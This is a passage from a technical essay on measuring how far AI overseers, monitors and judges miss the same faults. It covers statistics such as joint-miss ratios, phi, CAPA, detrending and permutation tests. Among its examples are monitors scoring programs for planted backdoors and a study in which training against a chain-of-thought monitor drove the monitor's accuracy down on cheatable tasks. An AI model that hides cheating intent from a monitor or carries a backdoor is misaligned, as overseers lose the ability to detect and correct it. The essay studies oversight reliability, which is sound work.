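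The breakdown by type matters because two overseers can be independent on one kind of fault and correlated on another. Ghanem's example is a verifier that fails independently of a code-writing model on memory-safety flaws but not on authorisation logic. A breakdown can also show where a correlation comes from. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated panels of three AI reviewers and switched on one shared cause of error at a time, such as a faulty tool. The panel failed on at most 1.3% of unsafe tasks without the shared cause and on between 82% and 99.6% with it. But when a given cause was active, two reviewers' failures were close to independent. With computation faults, they failed on 75.1% and 70.7% of tasks, and both failed on 52.0%, close to the 53.1% expected if their failures were independent. Nearly all of the correlation across all tasks came from whether a shared cause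 was present.

An overall figure also depends on the mix of easy and hard faults in the test. Overseers A and B in the running example have a correlation of 0.64 when half the faults are hard. If only a tenth are hard, the correlation falls to 0.39 and they jointly miss 9% of faults instead of 41%. A tester with separate results for easy and hard faults can reweight them to match the mix expected in use. Joint misses on easy faults deserve particular attention because, as *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out, when two models both fail a task that each would normally get right, a shared blind spot is a more likely explanation than difficulty.

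### Where the faults come from

Past records are a convenient source of cases, but they can undercount the faults that overseers miss together. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes estimating the correlation for each domain from validation logs, adjudicated tasks, red-teaming data (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or historical disagreements. But if two overseers gave opposite verdicts on a fault, one of them caught it, so a set of their past disagreements contains no joint misses. Logs have a milder form of this problem, because a fault that every overseer missed enters the record only if something else reveals it.

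Planting faults avoids this, because the tester knows how many there are. Ghanem reports that automated systems together found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities in the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, so none of them found the other nine. They also found 18 real, previously unknown vulnerabilities, but nobody can tell how many real ones they missed.

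It also matters who plants the faults. Ghanem considers an AI model that writes software (the builder) and a second model that checks it (the verifier). If both learned from similar data, a mistake that looks natural to the builder may look natural to the verifier too. Ghanem proposes to measure this with a coincident-failure ratio:

coincident-failure ratio = P(flaw escapes) / (P(builder makes a flaw) × P(verifier misses a planted flaw))

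Suppose the builder writes 1,000 programs and 100 contain a flaw. The verifier misses 60 of these, so 6% of all programs are flawed and get through. The verifier misses only 20% of flaws planted by someone else. If its errors were independent of the builder's, 10% × 20% = 2% of all programs would be flawed and get through. The ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 3, and a ratio of 1 would indicate independence.

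The planted flaws must come from a source other than the builder, because otherwise the ratio would be 1 for any builder and verifier, however closely related. If the tester had used the builder's own flaws here, the miss rate would have been 60%, the predicted escape rate would have been 10% × 60% = 6%, and the ratio would have been 1.

A high ratio may mean that the two models share a blind spot, or only that the builder's flaws are subtler than the planted ones, so any verifier would miss more of them. Comparing flaws of the same type reduces this problem, and Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type, with a confidence interval. Testing an unrelated verifier on both sets of flaws would also help, since a similar rise in its miss rate would suggest that the builder's flaws are subtler. Ghanem's article is conceptual and reports no measured ratios. Ghanem advises repeating the measurement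 whenever either model changes, and keeping the planted cases secret and rotating them, because an attacker who knows them can prepare for them.

### Four measures on one table

Suppose a tester plants 100 faults, each in one of a program's four modules, and asks overseers D and E to name the module that contains each fault. Naming the wrong module counts as a miss.

| | E misses | E catches | Total |
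|---|---|---|---|
| D misses | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| D catches | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

On four of the eight joint misses, D and E name the same wrong module.

The phi correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no data. It is the ρ in the formula for joint misses, and here it equals (0.08 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.25.

The joint-miss ratio is the observed number of joint misses divided by the number expected if the overseers failed independently. For example, if two overseers each miss 20% of 100 cases, the expected number of joint misses is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. If both miss the same 8 cases, the ratio is 8 / 4 = 2.

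Agreement when both err is the share of joint errors on which the two give the same wrong answer, here 4/8 = 50%. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used it for multiple-choice questions because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. The result should be compared with the chance rate, which is one third for two models that pick at random among three wrong options. The chance rate was 12.7% on another of their question sets, where most questions had ten options. The measure is useless for overseers that can only flag or not flag, because two that both miss a fault always give the same verdict.

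Chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), the measure that Goel and colleagues developed, combines several of these ideas:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each draws its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns. For one case this is the sum of p₁(o)·p₂(o) over all possible answers o, and c_obs is the average over cases. The expected agreement is

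c_exp = p̄₁·p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)·m

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct answer, and m is the average of 1/(k − 1) over cases with k options. The first term is the chance that two independent models are both right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option.

If a model reports only its answer, that answer gets probability 1. D and E agree on 68 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, so c_obs = 0.72. With three wrong options per question, c_exp = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.653, and CAPA is 0.19.

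CAPA therefore corrects for the agreement that comes from accuracy, and it doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement. It also takes confidence into account. Goel and colleagues give an example with two cases and two possible answers. One model gives the first answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6, and the first answer is right only in the first case. Both models choose the first answer each time, so their similarity is perfect on a measure based only on whether answers are right, but CAPA is 0.21.

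Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can be low even when two models always prefer the same answer. For example, two copies of a model that always splits its probability 60 to 40 between two answers and is right half the time have a CAPA of only 0.04. For overseers that act on their preferred answer, the version without probabilities better reflects how they behave in use.

CAPA also does not correct for item difficulty, so that takes a separate step. Its chance level assumes that an independent model is equally likely to be wrong on every case. In the running example, A and B err independently among equally hard faults, but the yes-or-no version of CAPA still gives 0.64, the same as phi.

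### When the measures disagree

Suppose another pair, F and G, face 1,000 faults. Each misses 50, and they jointly miss 10.

| Pair | Each misses | Both miss | Joint-miss ratio | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | 20% | 8% | 2 | 0.25 |
| F and G | 5% | 1% | 4 | 0.16 |

F and G are the more dependent pair by the joint-miss ratio, but D and E are more dependent by phi. The ratio is the factor by which multiplying miss rates understates the risk of a joint miss, and it can be large when misses are rare. Phi compares the excess joint misses with how much the overseers' misses vary, which makes the same excess look small. Knight and Leveson's programs are an extreme case, with a tiny correlation despite many joint failures. Neither measure shows which pair is safer, so a report on overseers should always include the joint miss rate. Here, F and G let through an eighth as many faults as D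 and E.

Phi has a further complication when miss rates differ. If one overseer misses a share p₁ of faults and the other a larger share p₂, phi cannot exceed

√( p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) )

If two overseers have miss rates of 5% and 50%, phi can be at most 0.23. At that value, the weaker overseer misses every fault the stronger one misses, so it adds nothing under an any-flag rule. Yang therefore reports both phi and phi as a share of its maximum.

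Yang also converts the joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers by dividing its logarithm by the logarithm of the overseers' geometric mean miss rate. Two independent overseers score 2, and two that miss exactly the same faults score 1. D and E score 1.57 and F and G score 1.54, so on this scale the two pairs are almost equally dependent.

CAPA can differ between pairs that have the same phi. If D and E never named the same wrong module, their phi would still be 0.25, but their CAPA would drop from 0.19 to 0.08. As in Joseph's objection to Knight and Leveson, which figure matters depends on whether anyone acts on a disagreement.

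### Noise can look like independence

An overseer whose verdicts vary a lot by chance will show little correlation with any other. A standard result from the theory of psychological testing gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = corr(θA, θB) × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

As before, θA and θB are the overseers' chances of missing each fault. An overseer's reliability is the correlation between its own misses on two separate runs over the same faults. If the correlation between θA and θB is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.25, the observed correlation between the two overseers' misses is only 0.2.

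In the running example, suppose that A misses a new random selection of the easy faults and of the hard faults on each run, and so does B. Each then has a reliability of 0.64. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.64 by 0.64 gives an underlying correlation of 1, which is correct because exactly the same faults are hard for A and B.

The observed correlation is still the right one for predicting joint misses, because luck does let one overseer catch what another misses. But a low correlation between weak overseers doesn't show that they have different strengths, or that the correlation will stay low as they improve.

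In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) studied 24 open-weight models that scored programs for signs of a planted backdoor. The more skilled a monitor was, the more its scores on backdoored programs agreed with those of the other monitors, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between skill and average agreement. Noise alone could produce this pattern, so Jha ran three checks. The correlation was 0.82 when Jha measured agreement by the order of the scores instead of their values, 0.65 when holding the spread of each monitor's scores constant, and 0.68 when leaving out the six monitors that did no better than chance.

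None of these checks measures reliability directly. The first check rules out an effect of the scores' scale but not of noise, which also affects how a monitor ranks programs. Rerunning the monitors would not have helped, because Jha's scoring method gives the same score every time. A tester could instead reword the prompt or write several versions of each backdoor, and see how much the scores change.

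### Pairs that share an overseer

Jha's 24 monitors form 276 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each monitor belongs to 23 of them. One unusual monitor can therefore shift 23 correlations, and a significance test that treats every pair as a separate data point will find effects that aren't there.

To test whether overseers from the same lineage make more similar errors, an analyst can use a permutation test, which avoids the problem by shuffling labels across overseers instead of pairs.

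1. Subtract the average correlation of cross-lineage pairs from that of same-lineage pairs.
2. Shuffle the lineage labels among the overseers, keeping the number in each lineage the same and leaving their errors untouched.
3. Recalculate the difference, and repeat the shuffle thousands of times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

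The choice of test changed one of Jha's conclusions. Pairing a monitor with a partner from another lineage improved detection by 0.0084 less, on a scale from 0 to 1, than pairing it with an equally skilled partner from its own lineage. An earlier analysis that resampled pairs gave a 95% interval of −0.011 to −0.006 for this difference, which suggests that mixing lineages slightly harms detection. But when Jha shuffled the lineage labels, differences between −0.012 and +0.010 were common by chance, and the p-value was 0.13. Even a correct test describes only the monitors tested, and a significant effect of lineage on agreement disappeared when Jha added two monitors.

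Small pools often cannot support a conclusion. Six overseers, three from each of two vendors, form 15 pairs, but there are only ten ways to split them into two groups of three, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1, however different the vendors are. With four overseers from each vendor, there are 35 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03.

### Three or more overseers

Three overseers may not fail independently as a group, even when every pair appears to. Suppose three overseers check the same 100 faults, each misses 20, and every pair jointly misses four. Independence predicts exactly four joint misses per pair, so all three pairwise phi correlations are zero. The number of faults missed by all three could still be anywhere from zero to four.

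| Overseers that miss the fault | Faults if independent | Faults in pattern 1 | Faults in pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 52 | 48 |
| One | 38.4 | 36 | 48 |
| Two | 9.6 | 12 | 0 |
| All three | 0.8 | 0 | 4 |

If one flag is enough to stop a fault, nothing gets through in pattern 1, while pattern 2 lets through five times as many faults as independence predicts. Under majority voting, pattern 1 does worse, letting through 12 faults compared with four in pattern 2. No analysis of the pairs could distinguish the two patterns.

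The uncertainty grows with the number of components. In Lagos and Ávila's models of 30 components with a pairwise beta factor of 20%, the first failure event involved an average of 1.24 to 6.0 components, depending on the model. With a beta factor of 50%, the average ranged from 1.94 to 15.

Averaging over pairs can also hide a group of judges large enough to decide the panel's verdict. If five of nine judges always make the same errors and the other four err independently, only ten of the 36 pairs are correlated, so the average correlation is 0.28 and the effective number of judges is 2.8. But the five are a majority, so the panel is wrong whenever they are. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes a "vulnerable-subgroup failure", in which the average error correlation falls and the effective number of judges rises even as wrong majorities become more common. A table like the one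 above, which counts how many overseers missed each fault, would reveal these wrong majorities and needs no more data than the pairwise correlations do.

### How many faults a test needs

Good overseers rarely miss the same fault, so a small test may contain no joint misses even if the overseers are far from independent. If they jointly miss a share q of faults, the chance of no joint misses among n unrelated faults is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If a test of n faults has no joint misses, the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is therefore about 3/n.

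If two overseers jointly miss none of 300 faults, the upper bound on their joint miss rate is 1%. This hardly narrows the range if each overseer misses 1% of faults, because their joint miss rate can't exceed 1% anyway. If they failed independently, they would both miss one fault in 10,000. Lowering the bound to that rate would take about 30,000 faults without a joint miss, but even independent overseers would be expected to miss three of those together.

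When no fault gets past a whole stack of gates, Yang gives only a lower bound on the number of equivalent layers. A few joint misses are not much more informative. Yang found that the rule layer and one judge both missed seven of 560 faults, which gives an exact 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 2.6% for the joint miss rate. Independence predicts 1.4%, so the true rate could be about a third of that or nearly twice as high. The two judges from one vendor both missed 29 faults, which is much clearer evidence of correlation because the interval of about 3.5% to 7.4% lies well above the predicted 1.1%. Breaking results down by fault type makes the estimates less precise. If the 560 faults divided evenly into ten types, a type with no joint misses would have an upper bound of about 5%.

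The 3/n rule also assumes that the faults are unrelated. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) shows how this assumption can mislead. Two AI models repeatedly had to return hazard codes for seven chemical substances. Independence predicted about three runs in which both would fail, but there were none. If the runs were unrelated, the probability of seeing no joint failures would be only about 5%, which looks like evidence that the models complement each other. But all of one model's failures came from a single substance and the other's from three. If chance decided which substances each model failed on, there would be no overlap four times out of seven. A test with 500 variants of ten basic faults may likewise be closer to a test of ten faults than of 500.

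## How the way a trend is removed changes the correlation

There are several ways to remove a shared trend from a monthly record before computing a correlation, and on the same data they can give correlations of opposite sign. Months that resemble each other also provide less information than the same number of independent months.

### Why unrelated series correlate

Between 1866 and 1911, the Church of England's share of marriages fell, and so did the death rate. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, found a correlation of +0.95 between the yearly figures. By the ordinary test of significance, the odds against getting this by chance were many millions to one, but Yule thought the correlation was meaningless.

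The ordinary test assumes that each year's value is unrelated to the value of the year before. Neither series came close to meeting this condition. Only one yearly death rate in the first half of the period was below the overall average, and only five in the second half were above it. The 46 pairs of figures therefore showed little more than that both quantities happened to start high and end low.

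A steady trend has the same effect on overseers. Suppose two evaluators' miss rates each fall by two percentage points a month, with independent monthly scatter of about two points around the trend. The expected correlation between the rates is about 0.74 over six months and 0.92 over twelve. It is higher over twelve months because the trend moves both rates further, while the scatter stays the same size.

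Series with no fixed direction can mislead in the same way. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random step. Yule showed that a short piece of such a series tends to slope up or down. If the first of ten terms is 1,000 units above the average of the ten, the last will be 579 units below that average, on average. If the terms were unrelated, the other nine would each be 111 units below on average, with no slope among them. Two sloping pieces correlate positively if they slope the same way and negatively if they don't.

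Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long, and tested each pair for a relationship at the 5% level. The test falsely found one in about three-quarters of the pairs. When they tried to explain one random walk with five unrelated ones, it found a relationship 96% of the time. A longer record doesn't fix this, because the correlation between two independent random walks doesn't settle towards zero as data accumulate. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, traces this result from Yule's simulations to a proof in 1986.

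Shared trends can also make unconnected AI systems appear to influence each other. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) paired AI agents from separate training runs, so that neither could have affected the other, and tested whether one agent's past actions helped to predict the other's next action. A sound test would have found an influence in about 5% of pairs. Their test found an influence in 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in another, because every agent explored less as its training went on. The problem remained when each agent's exploration declined at its own rate, so two overseers that improve at different speeds could also falsely appear to influence each other.

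### Six months of two evaluators

In this example, a developer tests a new pair of evaluators, A and B, every month for six months. The table gives the percentage of faults each one misses. Both have the same best-fitting straight line, which starts at 20% and falls by two percentage points a month.

| Month | A | B | Line | A minus line | B minus line | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
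| 1 | 21 | 21 | 20 | +1 | +1 | | |
| 2 | 17 | 19 | 18 | −1 | +1 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −5 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | 11 | 13 | 12 | −1 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| 6 | 11 | 11 | 10 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |

A correlation is the sum of the products of paired deviations, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations.

The raw correlation uses each evaluator's deviations from its average, which is 15% for both. The deviations are 6, 2, 1, −1, −4, −4 for A and 6, 4, −1, −3, −2, −4 for B. Their products add up to 36 + 8 − 1 + 3 + 8 + 16 = 70, and their squares add up to 74 for A and 82 for B. The correlation is therefore 70/√(74 × 82) = +0.90, which means that months that are bad for A also tend to be bad for B.

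After we subtract the line, the products are 1, −1, 0, 0, −1 and 1. They add up to zero, so the correlation is 0.00. In months when A does worse than its steady improvement would predict, B is no more likely than in other months to do worse than its own trend predicts.

The month-to-month changes average −2 for both evaluators. Their deviations from that average are −2, 1, 0, −1, 2 for A and 0, −3, 0, 3, 0 for B. The products add up to −6 and the squares to 10 and 18, so the correlation is −6/√180 = −0.45. When A improves more than usual from one month to the next, B tends to improve less. The negative sign comes entirely from two of the changes. Between months 2 and 3, B improved sharply while A improved only slightly, and between months 4 and 5, A improved while B got worse.

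Six months of data are too few to support conclusions about these correlations. Even if the monthly residuals are independent of each other, a residual correlation of 0.00 from six months has a 95% interval of roughly −0.88 to +0.88. The residuals may also be noise. If the developer tests 100 faults a month, chance alone moves a 15% miss rate by about 3.6 percentage points, which is more than any residual in the table.

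### What the raw and residual figures are for

As with easy and hard faults, the raw correlation is relevant to the total joint risk, because faults that both evaluators miss in a bad month still get through, whatever made the month bad. The residual correlation is relevant to what remains after the analyst accounts for the named trend.

For joint risk, however, the correlation has to come from individual cases. A correlation between monthly rates can be a very poor substitute. Suppose every month has the same number of faults, and A and B miss faults independently within each month. The joint miss rate is then the average of the monthly products:

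(0.21 × 0.21 + 0.17 × 0.19 + 0.16 × 0.14 + 0.14 × 0.12 + 0.11 × 0.13 + 0.11 × 0.11) / 6 = 2.37%

If failures were independent, overall miss rates of 15% would produce joint misses on 2.25% of faults. The shared trend adds only about one joint miss per 1,000 faults. Errors on individual faults therefore have a correlation of about 0.01, although the monthly miss rates have a correlation of 0.90.

The opposite mistake, treating a residual correlation of zero between monthly rates as evidence that A and B fail independently, is more dangerous. Monthly rates don't show whether A and B miss the same faults within a month. A residual correlation of zero is therefore compatible with any joint miss rate that fits the table, from 0%, if the two never miss the same fault, to 14.3%, if their misses overlap as much as possible.

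### Straight lines and curves

Subtracting a straight line on date is right when overseers improve at a steady pace and any deviations from it soon fade. When the pace changes, this method leaves part of the trend in the data. If two overseers' error rates fall quickly at first and then level off, both rates will be above their fitted lines at the start and end of the record and below them in the middle, so the residuals will correlate even if the overseers are otherwise unrelated.

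Subtracting a line is also wrong for a random walk, which has no fixed path to return to. Malla and Hu (2026), in *Do stationarity transformations improve time series forecasts?*, distinguish series that scatter around a fixed trend, which need the trend subtracted, from series that accumulate random steps, which need differencing. Subtracting a line from a random walk can create spurious cycles. The two kinds of series are almost impossible to tell apart in short records, and most records of AI overseers are short.

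A curve can fit a trend that changes at an uneven pace, but it can also remove real co-movement. Suppose a new kind of attack appears in months 3 and 4 of a six-month record and raises both evaluators' miss rates by five points in those months. An analyst would want to find this common weakness. Subtracting a straight line leaves the bump intact, because a bump in the middle of the record has no overall slope. A quadratic curve removes 57% of the bump's variance, and subtracting a separate average for each two-month block removes all of it.

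Papadopoulos and Psannis found the same trade-off. They recommend shuffling one agent's actions within short blocks of training time and checking whether the real data show more dependence than the shuffled data. This reduced false findings to 5.25% and 5.50% in the two games. But when a real influence built up slowly, the shuffled data retained it, so the test detected less than discarding the early part of training did. An analyst with case records could adapt the method to overseers by repeatedly shuffling one overseer's misses among the faults of the same month and counting the joint misses after each shuffle. This would test for dependence within months but not between them.

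In the example of A and B, removing a quadratic curve instead of a line changes the correlation from 0.00 to −1.00, even though the evaluators are the same. The curve leaves so little variation that what remains of B's series is an exact negative multiple of what remains of A's.

### Regression on capability

Date often stands in for capability, so an analyst may prefer to regress each overseer's errors on a direct measure of capability and correlate the residuals. This is the right adjustment for testing whether two overseers err together more than their skill would predict. The relevant capability may also be that of the system being overseen, if stronger systems make faults that are harder to spot. Adjusting for item difficulty works the same way, but across cases instead of months or models.

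Adjusting for an imprecise measure of capability removes too little of the shared trend. Suppose that half the variance in each of two overseers' miss rates comes from a common level of capability and half is independent noise. Their raw correlation is 0.5, and adjusting for a perfect measure of capability would bring it to zero. If only 80% of the variance in the measure reflects real capability, the adjustment removes only 80% of the common variance. Counting the common variance and the noise variance as 1 each, this leaves a covariance of 0.2 and a variance of 1.2 for each overseer. The resulting correlation is 0.17, which an analyst could easily mistake for a shared blind spot.

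The adjustment can also remove too much. If the analyst calculates capability from the same errors whose correlation is being measured, subtracting capability also subtracts part of those errors. And if the same training data made two overseers both more capable and blind to the same attacks, removing capability will also remove some of that data's effect. The residual correlation may then look low even though the common cause is still there.

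### Differences and moving averages

Differencing means correlating changes instead of levels. It is right when an overseer's error rate behaves like a random walk, for example because each retraining moves it up or down from its previous value. In Granger and Newbold's simulations, differencing cut false findings between pairs of random walks from 76% to 8%. They also cite a regression of British consumption on autonomous expenditure and the money stock for 1947 to 1962, which explained 99% of the variance in levels and none of the variance in changes.

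Granger and Newbold suggested analysing both levels and changes and interpreting the results together, rather than relying on differencing as a cure for everything. In Papadopoulos and Psannis's tests, differencing controlled false findings as well as any other remedy, but the result no longer measured the influence of one agent's actions on another's.

Over-differencing means differencing a series that did not need it, and it can hide most of the correlation produced by a real common cause. It magnifies monthly noise, because each change contains the noise of two months, and it shrinks slow movements, because they hardly change from one month to the next. Suppose two overseers' miss rates share a slow component with a variance of 1 that keeps 90% of its deviation from one month to the next, and each rate also has independent monthly noise with a variance of 1. The correlation between the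 levels is 0.5. Differencing leaves the slow component with a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 and the noise with a variance of 2, so the correlation between the changes is 0.2/2.2 = 0.09.

Malla and Hu ran forecasting experiments on 18 kinds of synthetic series and found that differencing every series was the worst of the fixed rules they compared. They measured forecast error rather than correlation, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason not to difference by default.

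Analysts use moving averages in two ways, which have opposite effects on the correlation. The first is to smooth each series and correlate the smoothed values. This can be reasonable if only slow movements matter, but it inflates the correlation because averaging cancels independent noise and leaves the common trend. Replacing the monthly rates of A and B with three-month averages raises their correlation from 0.90 to 0.99. Smoothing also makes neighbouring values more alike, so unrelated series are more likely to show a strong correlation by chance.

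The second use is to treat the moving average as the trend and subtract it. The average can follow a trend of almost any shape, but with a narrow window it also follows real co-movement, so subtracting it removes some of that too. For A and B, subtracting a three-month moving average leaves four points with a correlation of −1.00.

The same twelve numbers can therefore support almost any conclusion.

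| Treatment | Points left | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month moving averages | 4 | +0.99 |
| None | 6 | +0.90 |
| Straight line subtracted | 6 | 0.00 |
| Month-to-month changes | 5 | −0.45 |
| Quadratic curve subtracted | 6 | −1.00 |
| Three-month moving average subtracted | 4 | −1.00 |
| Mean of A and B subtracted | 6 | −1.00 |

An analyst who tries several ways of removing the trend and reports only one can pick the result they prefer, so it is best to choose the method before seeing the data.

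### Subtracting the panel's own mean

One way to estimate the trend for a panel of overseers is to use the panel's average error rate in each month. This requires no assumption about the trend's shape and removes any movement that affects all the overseers equally, but it also creates spurious negative correlations between them.

Let X₁ to Xₙ be n independent series, each with variance σ², and let M be their mean in each period. The variance of M is σ²/n. The covariance of M with any one series is also σ²/n, because that series makes up one nth of the mean. For two different series i and j, it follows that

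cov(Xᵢ − M, Xⱼ − M) = 0 − σ²/n − σ²/n + σ²/n = −σ²/n

var(Xᵢ − M) = σ² − 2σ²/n + σ²/n = σ²(n − 1)/n

Dividing the first by the second gives a correlation of

−1/(n − 1)

Yule states the same result for the deviations of n random observations from their own average. The deviations must add up to zero, so if one overseer is above the average, the others together must be below it, which makes the correlation negative. With two overseers the correlation is always −1, as in the last row of the table. With five it is −0.25, and with 24 it is −0.04.

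The correlation after subtraction is −1/(n − 1) even when the panel's members don't err independently. If every pair had a real correlation of 0.6, the residual variances and covariances would both be 0.4 times their values under independence, so the correlation would be the same. The average residual correlation therefore contains no information about how strongly the panel errs together. The residual correlations of individual pairs can show which pairs are more alike than the rest, provided the analyst compares each one with −1/(n − 1) and not with zero.

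Leaving the two overseers being compared out of the mean still distorts their correlation, because subtracting the mean of the other n − 2 from both adds the same term to each. Independent series then have a correlation of +1/(n − 1). Regressing each of the two on the others' mean avoids this in a long record, where the coefficient for independent series is close to zero. But the others' mean measures the trend imprecisely, so the regression may remove too little of it.

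### Release dates and benchmark scores

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed a time trend from real data, although the data were AI benchmark scores rather than overseers' errors. He used 19 language models' scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date. The lines explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores. He then correlated the residuals.

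Krakauer reports that this lowered the average correlation between the five benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71. All ten pairwise correlations stayed positive, ranging from 0.47 to 0.90. The real drop is probably larger, because elsewhere in the paper 0.82 is the average for a different set of eight benchmarks. In the set of five, a single component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance) explains 90% of the variance, which implies an average correlation of about 0.87.

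Even so, removing the effect of release date left most of the correlation in place. General capability may still explain what remains. Developers release large and small models at about the same time, and the small ones tend to score lower on everything. Fitting a straight line to scores by release date leaves these differences in the residuals. It also leaves some of the trend, because scores on several of these benchmarks level off as they approach their ceiling.

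Krakauer checks the detrended result, in which the first component explains 77% of the variance, against seven models from April to September 2024. Without any detrending, the first component explains the same share among these models. He argues that the match is no coincidence, since there is hardly any trend to remove within six months. But among seven models from the preceding 13 months, the first component explains 92%, more than in the raw data for all 19 models. The match therefore depends on the choice of period.

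Krakauer also removes the first component from the five benchmarks and finds an average residual correlation of −0.24, with seven of the ten pairs negative. The benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting the panel's mean, which by itself produces an average correlation of −1/(n − 1), or −0.25 for five benchmarks. Krakauer infers from the negative correlations that, beneath general ability, models gain one skill at the expense of another, but the average would be about −0.25 even if they didn't. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science have a residual correlation of +0.59, and school arithmetic and graduate science have one of −0.80. Both are far from −0.25, although 19 models are few to base such a pattern on.

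### A monitor's accuracy over a training run

The second case comes from *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026). They trained language models on tasks that could be passed by cheating, while a monitor read each model's written reasoning and judged whether that reasoning showed intent to cheat. During training they tracked the monitor's accuracy and the mutual information between the reasoning and the final output, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output. In some runs they rewarded the model for reasoning that the monitor accepted, and in others they added a reward for high mutual information.

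Anwar and colleagues smoothed both series and averaged each over repeated runs. They then calculated a rank correlation over the whole run and the average of ordinary correlations within moving windows of 50 measurements, or about 500 training steps.

| Task | Reward | Whole run | 50-point windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task and monitor | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics | Task and monitor | 0.87 | 0.48 |
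| Formal translation | Task and monitor | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| Formal translation | Task only | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Coding | Task, monitor and mutual information | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Mathematics | Task, monitor and mutual information | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Formal translation | Task, monitor and mutual information | −0.42 | −0.04 |

Calculating correlations within windows of a run crudely removes the trend, because deviations are measured from each window's average, not the whole run's. On the mathematics task with the monitor's reward, this nearly halves the correlation, which suggests that much of the whole-run correlation comes from both quantities falling during training. In the task-only runs on formal translation (turning mathematical statements into Lean), the correlation changes sign.

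The coding result is less robust than it looks. That run has only about 135 measurements, so a window of 50 covers more than a third of it and can still contain much of the decline. The two columns also use different kinds of correlation, so the windows may not explain all of the difference between them.

Smoothing also makes the correlation more uncertain. Granger and Newbold quote a formula for how much the correlation between two independent series varies by chance when each value carries over part of the previous one. Under the usual definition of the smoothing Anwar and colleagues applied, each value carries over 80% of the previous one. In a 50-point window, the correlation between two series of pure noise would then have a standard deviation of about 0.30, compared with 0.14 without smoothing. Averaging over many windows reduces this spread, but by less than the number of windows suggests,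 because neighbouring windows share most of their points.

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the monitor's accuracy and the mutual information are tightly linked when the model is under pressure to satisfy the monitor, and that the extra reward breaks this link. A simpler reading is that the correlation is weaker because the extra reward keeps accuracy from collapsing. On the coding task, the monitor's accuracy ended at 28% without the extra reward and 89% with it. The two measures then share less of a decline, so the correlation coefficient would fall even if the underlying relationship were unchanged. The reward's effect on accuracy is much clearer than its effect on the correlation.

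This case concerns one monitor and a property of the reasoning it reads, so it doesn't show whether two monitors weaken together. Neither Krakauer nor Anwar and colleagues remove the calendar-time trend from several overseers' error rates, and neither do any of the studies of AI judges and monitors described earlier. A study that did would need to test the overseers on a comparable mix of faults each time, because a shift towards harder faults would look like a decline in every overseer at once.

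The analysis would also need a long record. If the analyst subtracts a straight line and the residuals are independent from month to month, a residual correlation of 0.3 becomes statistically significant only after about 44 months, by which time a developer would probably have replaced most of the overseers. Weekly tests could produce the same number of points in ten months if the residuals were also independent from week to week. Recording each overseer's verdict on every fault would help more, because the analyst could then measure how often misses coincide within each month instead of relying on a few dozen averages.

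## Shared errors in benchmark records, before and after adjusting for difficulty

Public leaderboards record how dozens or hundreds of AI models answered the same thousands of questions, so researchers can compare far more models than in any of the tests of overseers described so far. The shared trend to remove from these records is the difficulty of the questions rather than a change over months.

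The errors of models on a leaderboard matter for oversight, even though those models are answering questions rather than checking anyone's work, because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge. If two judges have learned the same falsehood, they will tend to accept the same wrong answer.

Image classifiers, like language models, make correlated errors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, asked whether redundancy could reduce the test data needed to show that a self-driving car is safe. Even their most diverse image classifiers, which differed in training data, architecture and starting weights, had an error correlation close to 0.60. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made the individual classifiers worse.

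### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice records from two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected by chance |
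|---|---|---|---|---|
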